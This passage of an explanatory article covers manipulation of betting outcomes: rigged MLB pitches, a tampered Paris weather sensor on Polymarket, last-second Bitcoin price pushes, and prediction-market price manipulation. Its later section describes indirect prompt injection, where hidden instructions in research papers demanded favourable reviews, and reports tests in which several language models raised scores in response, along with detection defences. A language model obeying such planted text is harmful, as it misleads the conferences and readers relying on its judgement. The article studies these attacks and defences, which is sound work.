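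A more detailed model might measure how far each pitch missed, since a pitcher who must throw a ball has a reason to miss by a wide margin. Prosecutors said that Clase threw many of the rigged pitches into the dirt. But honest pitchers also throw into the dirt, and the prosecutor told the jury that a pitch could be both strategically sound and fixed. InGame judged the first of Ortiz's two flagged pitches inaccurate "but not unusually so", and the second far worse but by no means the wildest ever thrown. The Guardians' former catcher Bo Naylor testified that he had noticed nothing unusual about the seven allegedly rigged pitches he caught from Clase.

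Porter's early exits were more conspicuous, and a model of playing time could have flagged both games as unusual. But it would also have flagged the games of many players who were really hurt or ill, and the official reason for leaving would have seemed to explain the anomaly. At most, the model could have produced a list of games to compare with betting records.

The size of the bets is much better evidence. Suppose that unusually large bets arrive on every rigged first pitch but on only one honest first pitch in 5,000. Among the 10,000 pitches in the example, a monitor would flag one rigged pitch and two honest ones, so a third of its flags would be correct. If it then dropped the flagged pitches that were not balls, just over half of the remaining flags would be correct. A second large bet on the same pitcher twelve days later would be much harder to explain by chance. Defector similarly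 considered bets on single pitches easy to manipulate "but also easier to flag".

Winning streaks are weaker evidence of rigging than they seem. In a closing argument reported in Associated Press' *Prosecutor says Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz made so-so gamblers great* (2026), the prosecutor said that the pitchers had turned ordinary gamblers into the luckiest in the world. According to the indictment, one bettor included eight of Clase's pitches in combined bets and was right about seven. If each pitch had an even chance of being a ball, about 35 of every 1,000 people guessing on eight pitches would do at least that well. The messages and the size of the bets distinguish the bettor from those 35.

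Bet monitoring also failed for a long time. Bettors allegedly won $58,000 on a single pitch in June 2023, but the league's investigation began only in 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee (2025) asked the league why it had missed the scheme for two years when it had caught another player, Tucupita Marcano, after a tip from a legal bookmaker. Marcano had placed 387 baseball bets himself. A bookmaker can compare its customers' names with a list of players, but that check won't catch a player whose friends place the bets. Sportradar is a partner of the league, but James notes that its report for 2025 includes no baseball cases.

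The threat of detection may still have deterred some bets. One witness in the Clase trial said he stopped getting inside information when a scandal involving baseball star Shohei Ohtani's interpreter brought more scrutiny of betting, according to *Witness* (Purdum, 2026).

### Changing what people can bet on

If a forecast can't reveal that a player intends to rig an event, bookmakers can limit how much bettors could win from it. On 10 November 2025, a day after prosecutors unsealed the charges against Clase and Ortiz, MLB announced that its authorised betting operators would accept no more than $200 per bet on a single pitch. They would also exclude such bets from parlays, which combine several bets and pay out only if all of them win. The operators account for more than 98 percent of the American betting market.

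In the Ortiz case, the bettors allegedly made a profit of $13,000 on 15 June 2025 and paid $10,000 in bribes, half to each pitcher. Under the $200 limit, they would have needed 50 winning bets at the same odds, each earning a profit of $200, just to pay the bribes. Two bettors placed the original wagers, but 50 bets at the limit would probably require many more accounts, and each extra account holder might talk to investigators.

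Without the ban on parlays, bettors could get around the limit by combining several rigged pitches in one bet. At odds of 2.00 each, three pitches would turn $200 into $1,600, and eight would turn it into $51,200.

The betting limit does less to deter pitch-rigging done as a favour to friends. The indictment mentions no bribes to Clase before April 2025, so in 2023 the bettors may have had no bribes to recoup. A friend with one account could still win $200 at a time. The limit also removes the clearest warning sign, a very large bet on one pitch. Monitors would have to look for many accounts betting the maximum on the same pitch.

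Limits on single-pitch bets would not have stopped Porter, whose partners bet on his total for a whole game. In June 2026 prosecutors charged the former NBA player Malik Beasley with taking bribes to manipulate his points and rebounds in 2024, when he played for the Milwaukee Bucks. They allege that he agreed to do worse than expected in some statistics and better in others, in return for relief from gambling debts (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Former National Basketball Association Players, Current Player Agent, and Three Other Individuals*). His lawyers have told the court he intends to plead guilty to some charges. A limit on unders would address the promises a player can most easily keep, but not an agreement to try for extra rebounds.

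Gamblers can also return to bets on teams. In January 2026 prosecutors charged 26 men over alleged manipulation of college basketball games, much of it involving bets on the margin at half-time. Sportradar found that bets on total points and on the margin between the teams were the most common targets in basketball.

Baseball's limits are an agreement between the league and bookmakers. Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, had called for curbs after the suspicious bets on Ortiz became public, and later urged other leagues to follow baseball's example. The NBA, the National Football League and the body that governs American college sport were reviewing or restricting vulnerable bets, according to Birches Health's *MLB, Sportsbooks Announce New Limits on Certain Bets*. The Senate committee asked MLB for documents and details of any planned changes, but its letter did not propose a law.

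### Whether limits push bettors to unregulated sites

Critics argue that if legal bookmakers restrict a bet, customers will place it with offshore sites, which don't share their records with American leagues or police. MLB partly accepts this argument. According to Legal Sports Report's *MLB Caps Individual Pitch Betting After Indictments*, Commissioner Rob Manfred has defended regulated betting as a source of transparency but warned that one player can manipulate a single-pitch bet without affecting the game's result. That may be why the league limited these bets instead of banning them.

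The American cases support the concern about lost information. A betting company blocked much of the Porter payout, a legal bookmaker's tip exposed Marcano, and bets at regulated bookmakers in three states led investigators to Ortiz. If gamblers had placed the same bets offshore, the leagues might never have learned of them.

There is less evidence that customers would move. Birches Health, which treats people with gambling problems, states that offshore bookmakers generally don't offer bets on single pitches. The company has an interest in the subject, and its claim is general and doesn't measure where customers went after November 2025. Smaller bets on a pitch are still legal, so the limit gives a reason to leave mainly to customers who want to bet more than $200. Some of them may be wealthy enthusiasts, but fixers also need to place large bets, and they can move only if another bookmaker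 or a prediction market will accept those bets on the same event.

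## The heated thermometer in Paris: prediction markets and tampered outcomes

A bookmaker sets odds and can refuse a bet. On most prediction markets, customers trade with one another, and their trades set the price.

A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on rain tomorrow costs 25 cents. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 40 percent expects to collect 40 cents on average, so buying looks like a bargain. Someone who puts it at 10 percent would rather sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until few traders see a bargain left. Observers then read a price of 30 cents as a 30 percent chance. These readings can be good. On the platform Manifold, events priced near 40 percent have happened about 40 percent of the time, according to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*

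The market also needs a resolution source. A contract on a city's temperature has to name a weather station, and it pays according to what that station reports. Traders normally have no reason to distinguish between the temperature and the reading. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, observe that prices on elections or sport are useful forecasts partly because traders can't control the events. They put combined monthly trading on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi at about $24 billion in April 2026, nearly five times the figure seven months earlier. Also in April, two odd readings in Paris suggested that someone had taken control of a resolution source.

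### The readings of 6 and 15 April

Polymarket took bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day. It settled them with data from an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service, Météo-France. On the evening of 6 April, the reading jumped to 22°C after averaging 18°C that afternoon. One user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

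On 15 April the temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. Then it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and the humidity fell sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). One trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 stake, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). If the whole stake went into contracts paying $1 each, the trader bought about 21,500 of them for just over half a cent apiece, a price that implies about a one in 180 chance of winning.

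Reports differ on what the trader bet. Insurance Journal describes a bet that 18°C would not be the day's highest reading, while Kennedy and colleagues describe a bet on 22°C. The French analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the trader staked 20 times their usual amount. The trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, noticed both spikes and reported them to Météo-France. Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when a station records certain conditions, independently did the same. Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the service filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data system. Bets on the two days' contracts totaled about $1.4 million, and each contract drew more than double the usual volume. From 19 April,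 Polymarket used a station at another airport, Paris–Le Bourget.

Forum users suggested that someone had warmed the sensor with a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter, but nobody had confirmed the method when the story broke. A winning bet also doesn't prove that the bettor tampered with the sensor. The harm could have extended well beyond the market, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for take-offs and landings.

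### What a weather model could and could not know

A weather model starts from measurements of the atmosphere and estimates how the air will warm or cool. On a spring evening when the temperature has already peaked at 18.8°C, a good model would give almost no chance of 22°C, and it would probably be right about the air. The contract, however, paid on the reading:

P(reading reaches 22) = P(air reaches 22) + P(air does not) × P(someone fakes it).

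Meteorology can estimate only the first term. The last term depends on who can reach the sensor and how much they could win, which depends partly on the betting market. Suppose the air has a 0.1 percent chance of reaching 22°C. In hindsight, two suspect evenings in April's 30 days suggest a daily tampering rate of about 6.7 percent. The contract would then have been worth almost 7 cents, over ten times what the trader seems to have paid.

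Neighbouring stations made the fake reading easy to spot. Warm air that reaches an airport normally also warms the surrounding area, but Bubblemaps found that no other station nearby had recorded the spike. A monitor can automate this check by subtracting the median of the nearby readings from the station's own. If the neighbours all showed about 17°C that evening, the difference would have risen from roughly zero to almost 5 degrees in 12 minutes.

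The drop in humidity fits the same explanation. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating the air around a sensor lowers its relative humidity even though the amount of water stays the same. If air at 16.9°C and 60 percent relative humidity warmed to 21.9°C, its relative humidity would fall to about 44 percent. A gust of warm, dry air could have the same effect, so the comparison with other stations is the stronger evidence.

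A mismatch with neighbouring stations shows that a reading is wrong but not why, since a broken sensor can also jump by 5 degrees. The unusual bets showed a motive for tampering. Smaller tampering could also have gone unnoticed. If a day's high was 18.9°C and a bet depended on whether it reached 19.0°C, raising the reading by 0.1°C would be enough, and neighbouring stations often differ by more than that.

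### The investigation and the French block

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice by France's gambling regulator, the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ). In mid-July the regulator still wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked". It added that the case had exposed the lack of identity checks on French and European users of Polymarket.

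The same notice announced that on 16 July the regulator's president had ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's website. The dispute began before the weather bets. Polymarket had blocked trading from France in November 2024 after a formal notice from the regulator, but some users got around the restriction. In February 2026, ANJ's *Prediction market platforms* (2026) restated that such sites count as illegal gambling in France.

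The legal basis for the July order was France's ban on advertising unlicensed gambling, which carries fines of up to €100,000. The regulator argued that Polymarket's homepage broke this ban by displaying live odds. The site had 205,057 unique visitors from France in June. *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026) reported that the regulator also cited the risk of heavy losses and of manipulated bets. The suspected tampering therefore strengthened the case for the block but was not its legal basis.

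In July, Polymarket (2026) objected that it had already stopped French trading and kept the site open only as a source of information. On 21 August, Polymarket (2026) announced that it had filed a petition against the order, which it said had arrived during talks with the regulator. Lellouche (2026) similarly argued in *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information* that France was censoring a source that media around the world use.

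The two sides are arguing about the same live prices, which are both forecasts and offers to bet. Blocking the page denies French readers the forecast but does little to protect a thermometer. According to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026), people can still get around the block, and someone abroad could pay an accomplice in Paris. Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026) reports that several countries accuse the platform more broadly of giving people suspicious motives, including a temptation to start fires to win bets.

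### When tampering pays

Whether such a motive is strong enough to act on depends on a simple sum. Suppose someone holds N contracts, each bought at price p and paying $1. Tampering pays on average if

q × N > N × p + C + d × F.

Here q is the chance that the tampering works, C is its cost, d is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty, measured by how much the person would pay to avoid it.

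The Paris bet shows how far the expected gain from tampering can exceed its cost. The trader paid $119 for contracts that would pay about $21,500. If the tampering cost $100 and had an even chance of working, the expected payout was about $10,760, or roughly $10,500 after costs. If the tamperer thought the chance of being caught was 5 percent, a penalty would have had to feel as bad as losing about $210,000 to deter them. At a 50 percent chance, about $21,000 would have been enough.

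A manipulator's payout grows with the number of contracts, but heating a sensor takes the same effort however much money is at stake. Popular markets are therefore more tempting targets, because more people will take the other side of a large bet. The best targets are outcomes that traders consider almost impossible but that a tampered instrument can easily show. Contracts on these outcomes cost the least and, if the tampering works, pay the same dollar as any other.

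People tampered with the outcomes of weather bets long before prediction websites existed. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska cites an 1871 newspaper report of speculators who stopped up pipes to influence bets on rain in India. In American cities in the 1920s, gamblers offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperature record. In St. Louis, some gamblers altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers.

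### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

Some contracts settle on a financial price, which traders can move without tampering with a measuring device. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes. Someone who holds the "up" contract can buy enough Bitcoin just before the window closes to lift its price to the starting level or higher, and so collect the $1.

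Polymarket's resolution source was Chainlink, an automated service that combines prices from many exchanges and takes medians along the way. A push on Binance, the largest exchange, moves this combined price even though the method looks hard to manipulate, because traders profit from price gaps between exchanges and so close them quickly. The Binance price usually stayed within about 0.025 percent of Chainlink's.

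Dai and colleagues, from Stanford and Singapore Management University, compared Bitcoin trading on Binance before and after the launch. They divided each five-minute window into ten-second slices and measured the imbalance between buying and selling. After the launch, the imbalance in the last slice rose by about 50 percent relative to the rest of the window. In windows where the contract still traded near 50 cents, so that a small push could decide the result, the rise was 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the price change in those near-even windows reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would have lasted.

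They then flagged the tenth of windows with the most lopsided final trading, about 1,600 in eight weeks. When traders in a flagged window gave one side at least a 90 percent chance and the final trading went against it, that side lost 34 percent of the time. In ordinary windows, such favourites lost 1 percent of the time.

Those odds can make pushing the price profitable. Suppose someone buys 5,000 contracts on the unlikely side at 8 cents each, for $400, then loses $300 by buying Bitcoin to raise its price and selling after the price slips back. If the push works 34 percent of the time, the expected payout is $1,700 and the average profit is $1,000. The blockchain wallets carry no names, so the expected penalty may be close to zero.

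The researchers considered whether the late trades could be hedging. A dealer who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. But when a contract's outcome is almost certain, its value barely changes with the Bitcoin price, so there is little to hedge. A dealer would also buy gradually as the risk built up, whereas these trades came in a burst at the end.

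Every trade is public, so Dai and colleagues could add up each wallet's profits. They labelled 821 wallets as manipulators because each had traded in at least five flagged windows and gained at least $2,000 in them. Together these wallets made $8.2 million in the flagged windows and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the flagged windows.

The $8.2 million figure is less certain than the pattern of trading. The researchers chose the wallets because they had won, and some of the 243,000 wallets will have won by luck. Lucky winners would also be expected to break even elsewhere. The burst of Bitcoin trading doesn't depend on this choice. If nobody was pushing the price, it is hard to explain why the burst would appear only with the new contract and cluster in undecided windows.

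The paper's theoretical model suggests that ordinary traders lose even when no one manipulates the price in their window. After someone buys an "up" contract, Bitcoin dealers suspect that a late Bitcoin purchase is an attempt to push up the closing price, so they raise their price less in response. The closing price is then slightly less likely to favour the contract's buyer. A manipulator can make up for this by pushing the price, but an ordinary buyer can't.

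### Longer windows and averaged prices

Dai and colleagues proposed a longer window as one remedy. In their model, each Bitcoin order before the close is either a buy or a sell, and a push can change the result only if the two nearly balance. For an even number of orders n, the chance of an exact balance is

C(n, n/2) × ((1 − π²)/4)^(n/2).

Here π is the chance that an order comes from someone who knows which way the price should go, and C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to split the n orders equally. If π is 0.3, the chance of an equal split is 46 percent after two orders, 15 percent after ten and 7 percent after twenty, so one last order matters less often as trading increases.

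Evidence from Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract supports this. The contract used the same resolution source, but the imbalance in the last ten seconds rose by only about 7 percent, and the price did not reverse afterwards.

The other remedy is to average prices. On 14 August 2026, after Bloomberg had reported on the study, Polymarket's five-minute contract began using average prices over 60 seconds instead of prices at a single moment. If a push lifts Bitcoin by $60 for only the last ten seconds, the average rises by $10. The table compares the contract before and after the change.

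| Period in 2026 | Settlement price | Rise in last-ten-second imbalance | Strong favourite loses after a push against it | Strong favourite loses in ordinary windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Feb – 8 Apr | Single moment | 50% | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| 20 May – 6 Aug | Single moment | 30% | 27.1% | 0.7% |
| 14 Aug – 31 Oct | 60-second average | 13% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Some of the improvement in the fourth column is automatic, because averaging reduces the effect of any late price change, honest or not. The change in people's behaviour is more telling. After the switch, the extra late trading no longer clustered in the undecided windows. Dai and colleagues also looked for manipulators who pushed the price throughout the minute instead, and found little sign of them.

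### Moving the price instead of the event

Some people want to change the forecast itself. American politicians used to bet on themselves so that their chances would look better. A distorted price can mislead journalists, voters, and AI forecasters that read market prices.

Earlier evidence suggested that such attempts soon fail. In laboratory markets that Hanson, Oprea and Porter described in 2006, other traders expected the manipulators' biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. Camerer reported in 1998 that large bets placed at racetracks and then cancelled seemed to lose their effect within about 20 minutes. But the laboratory traders were mostly students betting on abstract questions, such as the number of balls in an urn, and each study could run only a few markets.

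Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024, when people there traded in a currency they could convert only into donations to charity. In each of 817 markets, the researchers randomly pushed the price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5 points or left it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank from about 10 points to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, when it was still far too large to be due to chance.

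The effect faded faster in markets with more traders. In those with at least the median number, a third of it disappeared within a week, compared with 17 percent in the rest. Prices also seemed to recover faster when the forecasting site Metaculus carried the same question, which gave traders an independent estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.096).

The researchers attribute this to traders learning from the price. Someone who sees a market rise from 50 to 55 percent may take the rise as news and raise their own estimate. In the researchers' simulations, the price never recovered if traders adopted the market's view. With 11 traders who kept their own opinions, it recovered by only about 40 percent, because each had limited money and was unwilling to risk much of it.

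A follow-up on 110 markets, using a currency that people could exchange for dollars, gave similar results over six days. The gap shrank, perhaps faster than before, but had not closed by the end. These trades cost $15.72 on average.

### Do manipulators pay for better forecasts?

Defenders of prediction markets reply that price manipulation may improve them. Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance, and a supporter of one side pushes the price up to 70 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell at 70 cents and gain 10 cents a contract on average, at the supporter's expense. If supporters do this often, more people will have reason to study the question. Hanson and Oprea showed in a 2009 model that the price can become more accurate as a result.

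The Manifold experiment fits this argument only in part. Other traders did push prices back, and did so faster when there were more of them, but most of the distortion remained after a month. One reason may be that traders had little to gain by correcting it. Manifold sets prices by a formula that holds a stock of "yes" and "no" contracts. With 1,000 of each in stock, moving the price from 50 to 55 percent means paying about 105.5 units for 201 "yes" contracts. If the true chance is 50 percent, those contracts are worth 100.5 units, so the manipulator has overpaid by 5 units, or about 5 cents, and a trader who researches the question and corrects the price can expect to gain only that much.

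A large market would offer a bigger reward, so the experiment doesn't rule out the argument there. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the distortion might last longer in such markets, because reversing it costs more and an expensive trade looks better informed. Nobody has tested this in large markets. They also note that they made only one trade per market, while a determined manipulator could keep trading.

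The argument is much weaker when someone tampers with the outcome. An expert on Parisian weather who saw bets on 22°C on the evening of 15 April would have correctly judged the weather, sold those contracts and lost money as a result. The only useful information was that somebody planned to heat the sensor. The Bitcoin data also support this. As the close approached in undecided windows, Polymarket's dealers cut the amount they offered to trade near the current price by about 64 percent instead of competing to correct the price.

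### Protecting the resolution source

After the Paris bets moved to Le Bourget, a single sensor still decided them. Using the median of three stations would be safer. If the stations showed 16.7, 16.9 and 17.1°C and someone heated the middle one to 21.9°C, the median would rise only to 17.1°C. To raise it further, a cheat would have to heat two sensors at once, with twice the chance of being seen. Using several sources protects a temperature bet better than a Bitcoin bet, because heating one thermometer doesn't warm the others, whereas a price change on one Bitcoin exchange spreads to the others within seconds.

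Averaging over time would also have worked in Paris. The day's high is fragile to bet on because a single extreme reading can decide it. If the contract had used the highest hourly average, and the sensor had read 21.9°C for 12 minutes and 16.9°C for the rest of the hour, that hour's average would have been only 17.9°C. However, the highest hourly average may differ from the official high, so traders would need to read the rules closely.

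Market operators can also limit how much a tamperer can win. Dai and colleagues mention caps on position sizes and a tax on trades in the underlying asset just before settlement. Caps work only if the operator knows who its customers are, since one person can open many accounts. American law already requires exchanges to list only contracts "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but the Paris bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, outside American regulation.

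Bans on trading by certain people also leave gaps. Polymarket announced rules against manipulation and the misuse of confidential information in March 2026, weeks before the Paris readings. In a letter on 9 April, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) called them "paltry, inadequate, and late". A ban on bets by Météo-France's staff would be reasonable, but it would not cover a passer-by who heated the thermometer with a hairdryer. Enforcing it would also require the identity checks that the French regulator found missing.

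Keeping temperature data from gamblers would hurt everyone else who uses it. In 1929, after rumours that the New Orleans office had stopped publishing hourly temperatures because of gambling, the head of the US Weather Bureau said the bureau could not very well withhold such important information from the public. The bureau had already asked newspapers to reject any weather report with erasures.

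A market could apply the same idea by delaying payment for a few days whenever a reading differs sharply from those of nearby stations. That would have caught both Paris spikes before anyone collected. But someone would have to decide whether a disputed reading counts, and losing bettors could pressure that person, as they did the journalist who reported the missile strike near Jerusalem.

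## Text written to sway language models that judge and forecast

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, now do some judging and forecasting. Employers use them to sort job applications, teachers to mark essays, and researchers to review one another's papers. Forecasters have them read the news and estimate the chance of an event. In each case the model works from documents whose writers often care about the result.

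### Why text is easy to manipulate

In the Nairobi experiment, sending text messages was the easiest behaviour to change, but each message still took someone a moment. Adding a sentence to a document to sway a language model takes a moment only once, however much depends on the decision, and it is as easy to do in a bad paper as in a good one.

Old spam filters scored text by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each word. A language model responds to what sentences mean, including instructions. If a reviewer pastes a manuscript into a chatbot and asks for an assessment, the model receives the request and the manuscript as one run of text. Developers train models to follow the user and treat the rest as material to assess, but training does not guarantee that they will. The model may therefore follow an instruction in the manuscript as if the reviewer had given it.

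Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. In March 2023 the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants then began hiding instructions in their résumés (Lin 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*).

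### Hidden messages in research manuscripts

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden messages telling AI tools to review them favourably. The Japan Times put the number of papers at 17. The authors had posted them on arXiv, a website for manuscripts that have not yet been peer reviewed, and had written the messages in white or tiny type. Smithsonian magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers* reported that the journal Nature separately found 18 such papers, all related to computer science, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries.

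Lin also found 18 papers containing messages to AI reviewers. Ten messages asked for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three supplied an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial faults to mention. Many of the messages were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

These counts are minimums, because authors could put a message in the version they send to a conference, which the public never sees, and delete it before posting the paper online. Lin searched four other preprint sites and found no such messages, so the practice may have been confined to computer science, or authors elsewhere may have been more careful.

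Some of those responsible told Nikkei that they were acting against "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many conferences and journals forbid reviewers from handing their work to a chatbot, so by this argument the message affects only reviewers who break the rules.

Lin objects that a real trap for reviewers who use chatbots would not need to help the author. Some teachers hide an instruction in an assignment to mention "Frankenstein" and "banana", which exposes pupils who paste the assignment into a chatbot. A hidden request for praise cannot expose reviewers this way, because honest reviewers also write favourable reviews, but it might get the paper accepted.

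The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) drew the same distinction in a 2025 statement, quoted by Willison (2025), which called a hidden message scientific misconduct if the author meant it to obtain a favourable review, but acceptable if it was meant to detect AI use. ICML compared trying to obtain a favourable review this way to offering a bribe, which is wrong even though reviewers are not supposed to take bribes. ICLR, another large conference, classed hidden instructions as misconduct in its 2026 policy. Philosophy News quotes an author who had not known that hidden messages were against the rules, and whose paper a conference rejected before review because it contained one.

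Conference organisers have since used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who break rules on AI use. For ICML 2026, a team led by Nihar Shah, the scientific integrity chair, put them into every submitted paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because they came from 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on AI use.

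The organisers of a third conference, NeurIPS, did something similar. One reviewer found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the committee had to tell reviewers who wrote in about the prompts not to hold them against the authors. The prompts also catch only reviewers whose chatbots follow them, so they will catch fewer as models get better at ignoring hidden text.

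### What the messages did to scores

The first tests suggested the messages might not work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real messages on a language model. The model listed weaknesses despite the instruction not to, and it rated the paper under review very highly even without the message. In Lin's own test, the messages made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. But Lin also cites research in which inserted text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

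Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. Twelve models each reviewed 898 NeurIPS and ICLR submissions twice, once as written and once with a hidden sentence demanding a positive review. The table covers papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10.

| Model | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 67% |
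| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 2% |

Three other models, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also resisted, raising at most about 8 percent of low-scored papers to 8 or more at any of the conferences. The success rate also depended on the papers, as the same hidden sentence led GPT-4o mini to raise 94 percent of low-scored papers from NeurIPS 2022 to at least 8, but only 26 percent of those from ICLR 2025. The wording of the message mattered even more in a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, so a model that resists one sentence may be swayed by another.

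Some models gave papers high scores even without manipulation. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored fewer than 7 percent of them below 8. Conferences that relied on it would accept weak papers even if no one tried to manipulate it.

A small average change can also hide large changes in the scores of individual papers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) inserted text into 50 rejected papers and gave them to several AI review systems, two of which changed their scores only slightly on average on at least one measure. The system with the smallest average change still had a standard deviation of 2.46 points in one measure of its scores, so some papers' scores moved by several points.

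All these tests measure the score a model gives, not how often a hidden message gets a paper accepted. Acceptance also depends on how many reviewers use AI, whether they rewrite what it produces, and what the other reviewers think.

Software can look for the messages before a reviewer sees the paper. Lin recommends comparing the text stored in a file with the text that a program can read from a picture of the page. Words that appear only in the file are hidden from people. Li and colleagues did not test any defences, so their results don't show how many messages this filter would catch. It would also miss visible sentences written to please a model. Another option is to limit the model's role. At the 2026 AAAI conference, every paper received an AI-written review alongside the human ones, but the AI gave no score.

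### Language models as advisers on gaming

Applicants can also use language models to find out what a scoring system rewards. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared the advice these models give with the best responses that the theory of strategic classification predicts. Using records on hiring, loans, law school admissions, personal income and public assistance, they trained a scoring rule for each setting and simulated 1,000 people who wanted a higher score.

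GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 acted as the advisers. Each saw a person's record and the features the person could change, and gave an amount of effort for each feature. The models did not see the rule, whereas the theoretical applicants knew which way it sloped. The prompt stated that an effort of e costs e²/2 and that the reward is the rise in the person's probability of success. The table gives the average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

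| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The models' advice came close to the theory in most settings, though they didn't see the rule, probably because common sense was a good guide to what it rewarded. For example, more education and computer skills help with getting hired. But in the loan data, the theoretical applicants put most of their effort into having more real estate loans, which the rule happened to reward. The models mostly advised people to cut their debts and earn more, which barely changed their scores.

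That advice may still have helped the borrowers. Xie and colleagues also estimated how much each person's true chance of repaying changed, counting only features they assumed to affect repayment. When a more complex model than the lender's rule determined repayment, GPT-5's advice raised that chance by 0.092, and the theoretical response raised it by 0.025. When the lender's rule determined repayment, neither helped.

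The comparison has a weakness, because the theoretical response was not the best available. Its average efforts, squared and added up, come to about 1 in every setting, which is a cost of about 0.5 under the formula in the prompts. The largest gain was 0.273, so applicants would have been better off doing nothing. The theoretical response called for too much effort because Xie and colleagues rescaled the slope of the rule to a fixed length, which exaggerates the effect of effort when the true slope is gentle. The advisers also recommended too much effort. In the law school setting, GPT-5's average advice cost at least 0.62 for a gain of 0.083. The study therefore shows that models can often guess which features matter, but not that they can judge whether a change is worth making.

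To get a better score, an applicant must find out what counts and then change it. General advice helps with the first step but does not make it easier to receive more phone calls or pay off a debt. People in Nairobi who could not see the rule often guessed wrong, so secrecy gave the score some protection. If everyone can ask a model for a good guess, secrecy will protect the score less, at least where the rule follows common sense.

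When the feature is text, a language model can also do the work of improving it. Suppose an admissions essay is worth up to 20 points, and a weak writer used to need several days of help to gain ten. If a model can provide the same gain in minutes and all applicants use one, most essays will earn similar marks, and readers will learn little about the writers from them. If only half the applicants use one, the marks will partly reflect which applicants had a model's help.

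Language models probably make gaming easier, but more for some features than for others. Xie and colleagues worked only with simulated people who followed the advice exactly. An experiment like the one in Nairobi could measure the effect directly. Researchers would give a randomly chosen half of the participants an AI adviser and compare how far the two groups changed their behaviour for the same payment.

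### Planted news

AI forecasters have improved quickly. On Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, well within the range of chance (p = 0.935). On another test, ForecastBench, several AI systems have become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

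The leading systems search the news before they answer, so anyone who can publish an article may be able to influence them. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this by adding invented articles to stored collections of real news and letting AI forecasters search them. Neither study put the invented articles on the internet.

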